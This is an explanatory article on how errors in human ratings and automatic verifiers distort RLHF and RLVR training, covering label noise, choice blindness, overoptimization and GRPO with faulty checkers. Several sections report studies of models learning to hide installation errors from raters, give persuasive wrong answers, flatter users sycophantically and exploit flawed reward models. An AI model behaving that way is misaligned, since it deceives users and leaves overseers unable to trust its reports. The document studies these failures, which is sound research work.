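Now suppose the website works perfectly, but a confident tone makes raters see any answer as 1.0 better, and only A is confident. The apparent gap is −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5, so raters choose A 62% of the time and the reward model gives A the higher reward even though it is the worse answer. Collecting more ratings makes the estimate of A's share more precise but doesn't correct the mistake. With 100 ratings, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 53% to 72%, and with 10,000 it runs from about 61% to 63%. The network can also learn to reward a confident tone in answers to other questions.

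A developer who knows that 20% of choices are reversed can recover the original 38% with the formula for imperfect tests: (0.427 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.378. To correct for tone, the developer needs to know the size of the bonus and can't infer it from the choices alone, because raters would make the same choices if tone had no effect and A really were better by 0.5. The biopsy labels were ambiguous in a similar way, since two explanations fitted the same data.

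### Reversing labels on purpose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured the effect of randomly reversing labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. Wu trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on 160,800 pairs with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed, then tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

The smaller network's accuracy at predicting the test labels fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the training labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. But the average gap between its rewards for chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For the larger network, the gap halved at about 33%.

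This pattern is unsurprising under the Bradley-Terry formula. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, and randomly reversing some labels tends not to change that. The reversals do shrink small gaps between rewards, roughly in proportion to Youden's J, which falls to 0.5 when 25% of labels are wrong. Wu's two figures lie on either side of 25%.

To see whether weaker rewards lead to worse choices, Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the chosen answers. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. The faulty models' own scores kept rising as they picked from more answers, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress. But because the scoring model was trained on the original raters' labels, the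 test measured how closely the choices matched those raters' judgement, including any mistakes they made.

The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This matters because raters probably make more mistakes on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas raters who can't tell two answers apart would mislabel only about half the pairs.

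Large labelling errors can go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only by inspecting the data months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### How often do raters agree?

The raters and researchers behind HH-RLHF agreed with each other about 63% of the time. Wu had 50 online workers rate pairs from the same dataset, and they agreed with its labels 56.1% of the time; random guessing would give 50%. Wu also cites a 2025 study in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples for systematic reasons rather than by chance.

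If every pair had one correct answer, 37% disagreement would mean that the researchers' and raters' error rates averaged at least 18.5%. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels are wrong, which would require the researchers to have made more mistakes than the raters.

But agreement can also be low when nobody has made a mistake. Under Bradley and Terry's formula, if every pair had a reward gap of 1.1, each rater would choose the higher-reward answer 75% of the time, and two raters would agree on about 63% of pairs. The formula doesn't specify why raters vary, and, as with expert panels, an agreement rate alone can't show whether they made mistakes or wanted different things.

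### Would raters notice the wrong choice?

Raters may not firmly remember what they chose or why. In a psychology experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often explained a choice they had never made. Psychologists call this **choice blindness**.

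Wu adapted the experiment to chatbot answers. Each of the 50 workers compared 20 pairs, and after four of their choices the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected. They then had to explain why it was better. They pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%). One worker had chosen an answer explaining that the name "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. When the page showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

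This is good evidence that a rater's written explanation can fail to reflect the reasons for the choice. It doesn't show that 91% of the labels, or any of them, are wrong, because the swap happened after the workers clicked, and an ordinary dataset would have stored those clicks correctly.

The workers may also have noticed more than they reported. Their explanations described the answer they had originally chosen in 69 cases and the one on the page in 42. Nine workers who never objected during the task described the swap in a later questionnaire. Wu argues that silent noticing makes no difference, because it would leave the same corrupted label in the data. That would be true if a platform swapped answers before storing the choice, but raters do not normally face such swaps.

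A different weakness of LLM judges is that they can give in to pressure to change their choice. Wu tested 15 models, none of them among today's strongest. When Wu falsely told each model that it had chosen the answer it rejected, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. But when Wu correctly stated a model's choice, called the other answer much better and suggested that it reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

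### Can working conditions bias a whole dataset?

Some annotators spend long shifts reading about violence, abuse or suicide. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that this strain could change which answers they reward. A distressed rater might come to prefer a chatbot that offers immediate comfort over one that moves on to practical advice.

Suppose raters choose a comforting answer 50% of the time when rested and 65% when under strain, and a fifth of the ratings come from strained raters. The comforting answer then wins 53% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.65). Its fitted reward rises by log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, relative to the other answer.

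Even a small advantage can matter once a developer trains a policy on the rewards. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from its original behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that, with a penalty of strength λ, the advantage multiplies the ideal policy's odds of giving the comforting answer rather than the other by exp(0.12/λ). If λ is 0.1, the odds are 3.3 times as high.

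Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the bias. If strain also makes colleagues' ratings more alike, a large workforce provides less information than its size suggests. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, a within-group correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number of independent raters to 1,000/(1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48. The correlation makes the bias harder to measure but does not change its average size.

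The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that it operates in preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers as illustrations and collected no ratings. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. They plan a pilot study of three versions of one open model to test whether their measures of comforting language are reliable. Even if the versions differ, the pilot could not show that strained raters were the cause. Showing that would require records of what raters had seen before each rating, or an experiment on the raters.

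### Telling preferences from mistakes

Suppose a rater always chooses the more confident of two answers. The rater may like confidence, may want accurate answers and mistake confidence for accuracy, or may dislike confidence but always pick the answer they want least. The last explanation is absurd, but all three predict the same choices.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this problem arises for any behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's skills and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

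Watching the person for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Biopsy labels are different because a better biopsy could show which of two explanations was true.

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, but that doesn't work here either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible:

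- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always fails.

Each explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which any correct explanation must also contain in some form. Reversing both the reward and the planner makes a program only slightly longer. So the theory that a rater wants accurate answers and usually picks them is hardly simpler than the theory that the rater hates accurate answers and usually fails to avoid them.

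These results require a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest that any sensible explanation of human behaviour is much longer than the absurd ones. They argue for this informally, noting for example that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, but they do not prove it. The argument about reversed preferences does not depend on this claim.

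A developer can still learn people's preferences, but only by making assumptions about them that their behaviour alone cannot establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and point out that people must share some of them, because they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally.

Developers make such an assumption when they fit the Bradley-Terry formula and train a model to maximize its rewards. They treat any consistent tendency in the choices as something raters want, and the remaining variation as chance. On that assumption, the 1.0 bonus for confidence is a preference. A developer might instead call it a mistake, because raters stop choosing a confident answer once they learn that it is false. This is a good reason, but it relies on the further assumption that people judge better when they know more.

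### When would more ratings stop helping?

Two papers from 2025 try to prove more specific limits on what a model can learn from human feedback. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers two possible worlds that differ only in a share *α* of situations, where the better action in one world is the worse action in the other. In those situations, ratings depart from a 50-50 split by an amount *ε*. Elsewhere they are coin tosses. Let *γ* be the average value lost by acting as if in the wrong world. Gaikwad proves that after *n* ratings, the expected loss in at least one of the worlds is at least:

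(*γ*/4) × exp(−*nακ*), where *κ* = 4*ε* × artanh(2*ε*)

This minimum shrinks quickly as ratings accumulate, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*. If *α* is 5% and *ε* is 0.1, the minimum is about 17% of *γ* after 100 ratings and 0.4% after 1,000.

Gaikwad's definition of the bias also has a problem. With *ε* at 0.1, ratings favour the better action 60% of the time in one world and 40% in the other. If action A is better in the first world and action B in the second, raters choose A 60% of the time in both, so no number of ratings would show which world we are in. Gaikwad proposes identifying the affected situations and following the majority of ratings there, but this would select A in both worlds, which is wrong in the second.

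The remedy works if ratings favour the better action 60% of the time in both worlds, as the formula for *κ* also assumes. But such ratings are noisy rather than misleading, so the theorem describes how quickly a learner can overcome noise, not a bias that more feedback of the right kind can cure.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats a person giving feedback as a channel that can carry only a limited amount of information. Suppose a user might want any of 1,024 equally likely things. Identifying the right one takes 10 bits, but the user's message carries at most 3. Fano's inequality, a standard result, then implies that a learner will guess wrong at least 1 − (3 + 1)/10, or 60%, of the time. Cao concludes that more data cannot lower this minimum error rate.

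That conclusion depends on the learner getting only one message about each target. Three people sending independent messages about the same target could convey up to 9 bits in total, and the minimum error would then fall to 1 − (9 + 1)/10, or zero. The theorem reasonably describes an assistant that must guess what a stranger wants from one short request. It does not show that thousands of ratings about a shared target must leave the same error, unless the extra ratings only repeat what the first one conveyed.

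Cao also derives an upper limit on error, but acknowledges that it concerns fit to the observed feedback and applies to what people really want only under further assumptions linking the two.

The amount of information in a rating does not measure its bias. A rater who always picks the worse answer conveys as much information as one who always picks the better answer, since anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it. A reward model trained on the reversed ratings without that correction would learn to prefer worse answers, however much information the ratings carried.

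### Can a preference be wrong?

Whether the bonus for confidence is an error depends on what the rating is meant to measure. Some ratings are meant to record a fact, such as which of two answers gives the correct dose of a medicine. Raters can get this wrong, just as radiologists can misread a scan. If 62% of them choose the confident answer with the wrong dose, 62% of the labels are wrong, and the reward model should not learn the bonus.

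Other ratings express a **taste**, such as which of two poems a reader enjoys more. A reader who prefers a poem because it sounds confident is not making a mistake, so the reward should include a bonus for confidence. The label can still be wrong if the reader clicks the wrong button or reads only the first verse. Two readers with opposite tastes can both give correct labels, but a single reward model fitted to both will match neither reader's taste.

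A rating can also be a **prediction of later approval**. A student who chooses between two study plans may prefer the one that promises quick results, then regret it after the exam. The student knew which plan was more appealing at the time but misjudged which would be more satisfying later. We can check such a rating only by asking the student again after the exam, when they may also be blaming the plan for an unusually hard exam.

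Wu's workers had to select the better answer, and for the question about the morning star, "better" could have meant more accurate, more pleasant to read or more useful later. A dataset usually stores choices made for any of these reasons as the same kind of click. Asking raters a narrower question would at least make it clearer what counts as a mistake.

Moral choices are harder to classify, because people disagree about whether there are moral facts for raters to report. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons over up to two weeks, and six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more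 trade-offs.

Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time by considering fewer of the patients' characteristics, while others varied with no clear pattern. Models trained on the choices of the least consistent people had error rates 5% to 16% higher than models trained on those of the most consistent people.

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or lapses of attention. This is sensible, but the choices alone don't show which kind of change occurred. Someone who gives a kidney to a parent of three on Monday, but on Thursday gives it to the patient who has waited longest, may have thought harder, lost concentration or found the two claims equally strong, in which case neither answer was a mistake.

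## What happens when a model is trained to win fallible human approval?

A policy, unlike a classifier, produces the cases that people judge. If raters tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, training leads the policy to produce more answers of that kind. The raters' error rate can therefore be much higher after training than developers measured beforehand.

### How training changes the raters' error rate

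Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 35% are plainly wrong and 5% are wrong but persuasive. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 95% of the persuasive ones, so they approve 21% of all wrong answers. A developer then trains the model using the approval rate as the reward, with the usual penalty of strength λ for moving away from its original behaviour. The optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

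| | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Raters approve | Wrong answers that raters approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 35% | 5% | 62% | 21% |
| λ = 0.2 | 89% | 1% | 10% | 90% | 87% |
| λ = 0.02 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 93% | 95% |
| λ = 0.01 | 7% | 0% | 93% | 95% | 95% |

With the strongest penalty, training raises accuracy to 89%, although raters now approve most of the remaining wrong answers. With weaker penalties, the small advantage of persuasive answers over correct ones dominates training, and accuracy collapses while approval keeps rising. The raters still judge each kind of answer as they did before, so only the mix of answers has changed.

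*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a shift like this with a model in place of the rater. The policy proposed changes to how language models are trained. GPT-6 Sol, which had seen the results of 100 real experiments, predicted how much each change would help, and the prediction served as the reward. After 16 steps of training the policy, GPT-6 Sol ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly. After 128 steps, it ranked only 37% correctly, which is worse than guessing. It had overrated one harmful change, which grew from 30% to 79% of the policy's proposals for one family of models.

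The predictor did better when Lin and colleagues periodically ran the current policy's highest-rated proposals and gave the predictor the results. Its accuracy then stayed above 60%, and the harmful change fell to 8% of proposals. Testing randomly chosen proposals instead led to a worse policy, probably because random testing often missed the overrated ones. Lin and colleagues could run a proposal to find out whether it worked, but people who rate chatbot answers often have no such test.

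### An error message that nobody sees

Raters can also make mistakes because they see only part of what a model did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an assistant that installs software while a rater reads the log. Installing the graphics drivers is worth 1 point to the user. The assistant can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point.

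Suppose half of all attempts to install CUDA succeed. If the log confirms the drivers and doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after installing the drivers, for a total of 1, or tried to install CUDA and hidden the failure, for a total of −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely will value the log at −2. If the log showed the error, the rater would know the total was −4, so the rater will score the hidden failure higher than the admitted one.

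| Assistant's behaviour | True average | Average as the rater believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The return is the total reward from a task. A rater's estimate of the return is an average over everything that could have produced what the rater saw, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each possibility is. Raters choose between outputs according to this estimate, so RLHF trains the assistant to maximise it, which leads the assistant to hide its errors.

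A more suspicious rater would prevent this. If the rater put the probability that a silent log hid a failure above 5/6, they would rate it below a log with an error message. But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose only 10% of attempts to install CUDA succeed, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure will value stopping at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors showing has a return of −2.5, which the rater estimates correctly, so RLHF favours an installation that will probably fail.

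Lang and colleagues define both problems by comparing one policy with another. A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if, on average, raters overestimate its return by more than they overestimate the other policy's, and believe its return is higher. It shows **overjustification** if raters underestimate its return by less but its true return is lower. Overestimates and underestimates count separately, so they don't cancel out. Neither definition requires the model to intend to deceive anyone.

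"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best, and would reject one that is, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the returns they believe each option earned, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy with the highest believed return. It also assumes that the rater doesn't know the policy. A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaved would make no error on average.

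Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the reason as an inequality. A policy's believed return is its true return plus the rater's average error. For a worse policy to look best, the error must favour it by at least as much as its true return falls short. Hiding errors leaves the user 0.5 points worse off on average, but the rater overestimates its return by 1.5 points. The theorem doesn't establish how large such losses will be in practice.

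### Can training allow for what raters cannot see?

A developer who knew what raters believed could include those beliefs in the formula that turns choices into rewards. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong action every time. With the beliefs included, training found the best action in three of them.

It failed in one version of the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has suppressed errors, so raters' choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function that gives a very high value to succeeding with errors suppressed fits every choice as well as the true one, and more ratings would not distinguish the two. One of the three successes was also luck, since the same ambiguity was present. In another example, where the assistant installs a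 Python package and can produce a long log to prove it, raters' choices are enough to determine the return.

Where there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the raters' beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return. But someone still has to specify those beliefs, and Li and colleagues point out that hand-written descriptions of them don't carry over to open-ended tasks.

Limited evidence also affects language models that judge other models. In *OSReward* (2026), judges saw only the last five screenshots of an agent's work on a computer. On one benchmark, 88% of their mistakes favoured the agent. The share of failures they accepted rose from 20% to 37% on tasks longer than 16 steps. Showing them up to 16 screenshots did not consistently help.

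### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the danger on people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The 35 evaluators of the reading task had three minutes per answer, and the 10 students who evaluated programs had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. All judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

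For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built from general chatbot ratings and another with a reward model built from ratings of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually written only a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
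|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Those programs were harder to read, and one passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set.

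The "correct" answers were also human judgements. Three to five people decided which option was right for each story, and people also wrote the full set of programming tests, in both cases without a time limit. The evaluators' error rate is therefore how often they disagreed with more careful people. Mistakes in the answer key probably don't explain much of the rise, because the same key was used to score the models before and after training.

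The training set-up is a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. The code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text, according to a check by GPT-4o. The reward model received none of the story. Under these conditions, a policy can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

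Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, used a newer base model and had it reason step by step. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. Most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

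According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately and that doing so was realistic. That is a reasonable defence of limiting what the reward model sees, since busy raters often don't check a long source. It is a weaker defence of hiding most of the story from the policy, because the policy then has no honest way to win approval.

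Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The original evaluators did misjudge the trained models' outputs more often, so the experiment still shows that optimisation can produce outputs that fool people, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does so. The programming result is less affected, but the software also shortened about a third of the problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

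### Too much optimisation

Earlier experiments also showed the collapse in the first table. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised policies against those models, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the score the policies were maximising kept rising.

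They described the gold score with the formula *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*). Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. The values of *α* and *β* depend on the reward model's size and training data. If *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, the score peaks at 2.7 when *d* is 2.7, and all the improvement is gone when *d* reaches 7.4.

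Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same formula fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the problem also occurs when a developer uses a reward model only to select among finished answers.

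More ratings delay the fall only slightly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the possible gain by only about 41%. A plain logarithm fitted the gains almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but returns diminish rapidly under both. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

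In these experiments, the gold model's judgement is correct by definition, and the reward models fail because they have learned it imperfectly. Human raters, however, can be wrong. In the first table, accuracy falls to 7% even though the reward matches the raters' approval exactly, so unlimited ratings from the same people would not prevent the fall.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it to raters who favour answers that agree with the user, a bias that the reward model then learns. They prove that weak optimisation increases sycophancy if agreeing with false claims earns a higher average reward than correcting them. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the averages, so training can favour a few agreeable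 answers with very high rewards even when corrections score better on average.

The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with false claims before training. If every agreeing answer gets 0.5 more reward than every correction, and λ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*, or about 2.7. A model that agreed with a false claim 20% of the time will then agree 40% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2.7% of the time. Training therefore adds much less sycophancy to a model that reliably gets the facts right.

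In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose penalising agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from rising during training, which would leave any existing sycophancy in place. They also cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed a decline in a model's behaviour to overweighting short-term preference signals. Chandna and colleagues also accept that deployed systems have learned to mislead people, but they attribute this to feedback from users, who differ from paid annotators.

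Training a model to have a manner people like can also make it less accurate. According to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training models to be warm increased their errors by 11 percentage points when users stated a false belief. The warm models also made 6.8 points more errors on the original questions, so agreeing with users explains only part of the increase. The models were trained for warmth rather than approval, so the result doesn't show that raters' mistakes caused the errors.

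*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce sycophancy by telling a model during training how strict its evaluator is. On average, these models wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training on the same flawed reward, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels describing the evaluators. Three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the original model's sycophancy, so the method was unreliable.

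## How much checker error can reinforcement learning tolerate?

A policy can learn from an automatic checker's mistakes just as it can from a rater's. The harm varies widely, depending mostly on whether the policy can learn to trigger the mistakes. In one RLVR experiment, researchers reversed a fifth of the rewards with little visible drop in performance. In another, training with a checker that at first rarely passed wrong answers left the policy able to solve almost nothing.

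### From eight answers to one update

Most RLVR experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative of it. The policy writes several answers to the same problem, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates each answer's **advantage**:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

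Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are right. A perfect verifier passes only those two, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, a gap of 2.31. If all eight had passed or all had failed, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the problem.

Now suppose the verifier fails one of the right answers and passes one of the wrong ones. Two answers still pass, so the advantages for passing and failing are the same as before, but one of the passing answers is now wrong. The average advantage is 0.58 for the right answers and −0.19 for the wrong ones. The gap has shrunk to 0.77, but it still favours the right answers.

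### Wrong keys and faulty comparisons

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) distinguishes wrong rewards caused by an incorrect answer key from those caused by a faulty program for comparing answers with a correct key. If the key lists 12 when the answer is 13, the verifier rejects every response that gives 13 and accepts any that gives 12. If the key lists 1/2 and the policy writes 0.5, a program that compares the two character by character will reject a correct answer.

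Faulty comparisons between answers and the key are common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an audit of four configurations of widely used maths checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Programs like these mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while test suites and LLM judges more often accept wrong ones. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, when language models wrote tests to repair weak suites for coding tasks, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

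### Why the sign of J matters

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how checker errors affect GRPO. An answer's average reward is its chance of passing the checker, so the average reward of a right answer minus that of a wrong one is Youden's J.

GRPO subtracts the same group average from every reward, which leaves this difference unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation, *σ*. Therefore:

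average advantage of right answers − average advantage of wrong answers = J/*σ*

In a large group, *σ* is √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the share of answers that pass. The faulty verifier in the example passed one of two right answers and one of six wrong ones, so J was 1/2 − 1/6, or 0.33. Two of the eight answers passed, so *q* was 0.25 and the formula gives a *σ* of 0.43. Dividing J by *σ* gives the gap of 0.77.

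Let *p* be the share of the policy's answers that are wrong. In the simplest version of Rad and colleagues' model, *p* falls at a rate proportional to:

(J/*σ*) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Everything here except J is positive as long as the policy gives some right answers and some wrong ones. So if J is positive, the policy improves until it is always right. If J is zero, the policy doesn't change, and if J is negative, it gets worse until it is always wrong. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is above zero, errors affect how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up.

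They estimate that training takes about twice as long when J is 0.5, but their formula implies a longer delay near the end of training. A verifier that fails 25% of right answers and passes 25% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. With this verifier, a policy that is right half the time learns half as fast as it would with a perfect one. Once only 1% of its answers are wrong, it learns about a ninth as fast, because most of the variation in rewards comes from right answers that the verifier has failed.

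The result also depends on several assumptions:

- The verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, so every wrong answer to a problem is equally likely to pass.
- Each training step is small and uses fresh answers from the current policy.
- The policy already gets the problem right occasionally, because training can only reinforce answers that it produces.
- Training has no penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a penalty, accuracy settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J then means lower accuracy however long training lasts.

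### Testing the prediction on code

Rad and colleagues tested their model by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to solve Python problems. They checked each program with a test suite, then changed some of the results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows the average of five runs after 1,410 training steps.

| J | Wrong programs passed | Right programs failed | Problems solved |
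|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed at zero, as predicted. But the claim that errors don't affect the final result remains untested, because every model trained with a faulty verifier was still behind when training stopped.

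In the two rows with a J of 0.3, passing wrong programs did more harm than failing right ones. The formula suggests this is because rewards vary much more when the verifier passes wrong programs. If 12.8% of programs are right, J/*σ* is 1.56 for the verifier whose only errors are failing right programs and 0.68 for the one whose only errors are passing wrong ones. The first verifier still has an advantage in groups of eight, the size used here, but a smaller one, because it often fails all eight programs and the policy then learns nothing from the group.

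### Reversing a fifth of the groups

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached an encouraging conclusion with a larger model, Qwen3 8B. The model wrote 16 programs for each of several hundred short Python problems, and the reward for each program was the share of tests it passed. The researchers chose some of these groups of 16 at random and reversed every test result in them. After training, they scored the models on 90 other problems, using correct test results.

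Late in training, models with 20% of their groups reversed scored 0.6 percentage points lower than models with correct rewards. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points lower to 1.8 points higher, so a modest loss is possible. The models scored 2.0 points lower at 30% and 8.4 points lower at 40%.

Reversing every label in a group flips the sign of each advantage. If this happens to a share *r* of groups, the average advantage is 1 − 2*r* times the correct one. When *r* is 20%, it is 60% of the correct value, so the policy still moves in the right direction on average.

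Errors on individual answers did more damage than errors on whole groups. The best score was 0.900 with correct rewards. Reversing 10% of whole groups lowered it to 0.891, and reversing the results of 10% of individual programs lowered it to 0.864. J is 0.8 in both cases, but individual errors also increase the spread of rewards. If one answer in 16 is right and rewards are pass or fail, a perfect checker produces a gap of 4.1 between right and wrong answers. The average gap falls to 3.3 when 10% of whole groups are reversed, and to 2.2 when 10% of individual answers are, because far more wrong answers than right ones then pass. Only two runs used individual reversals, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

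Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test suite with a judge, a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the policy then got worse even as the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the tests that programs really passed, so the smaller judge probably did most of its harm by marking failed tests as passed. However, each judge was used in only one run and judged a different policy's programs, so the experiment can't establish the cause.

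This result is much less reassuring than the one for reversed groups. The random reversals changed each time the policy returned to a problem, so they tended to cancel out. A judge may make the same mistake every time it grades a certain kind of program, and those errors are less likely to cancel out.

### A wrong answer key that was partly right

Some earlier studies suggested that RLVR could tolerate even worse labels. Zhu and Kang examined one in which researchers trained a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on an answer key that was supposed to contain only wrong answers. The model came within 5% of the accuracy it reached when trained on correct answers.

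The supposedly wrong answers were the model's own attempts that had been marked wrong. Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 20 and found that 8 were right. The original key sometimes listed only one of several valid answers, and the comparison program sometimes rejected a right answer written in a different form.

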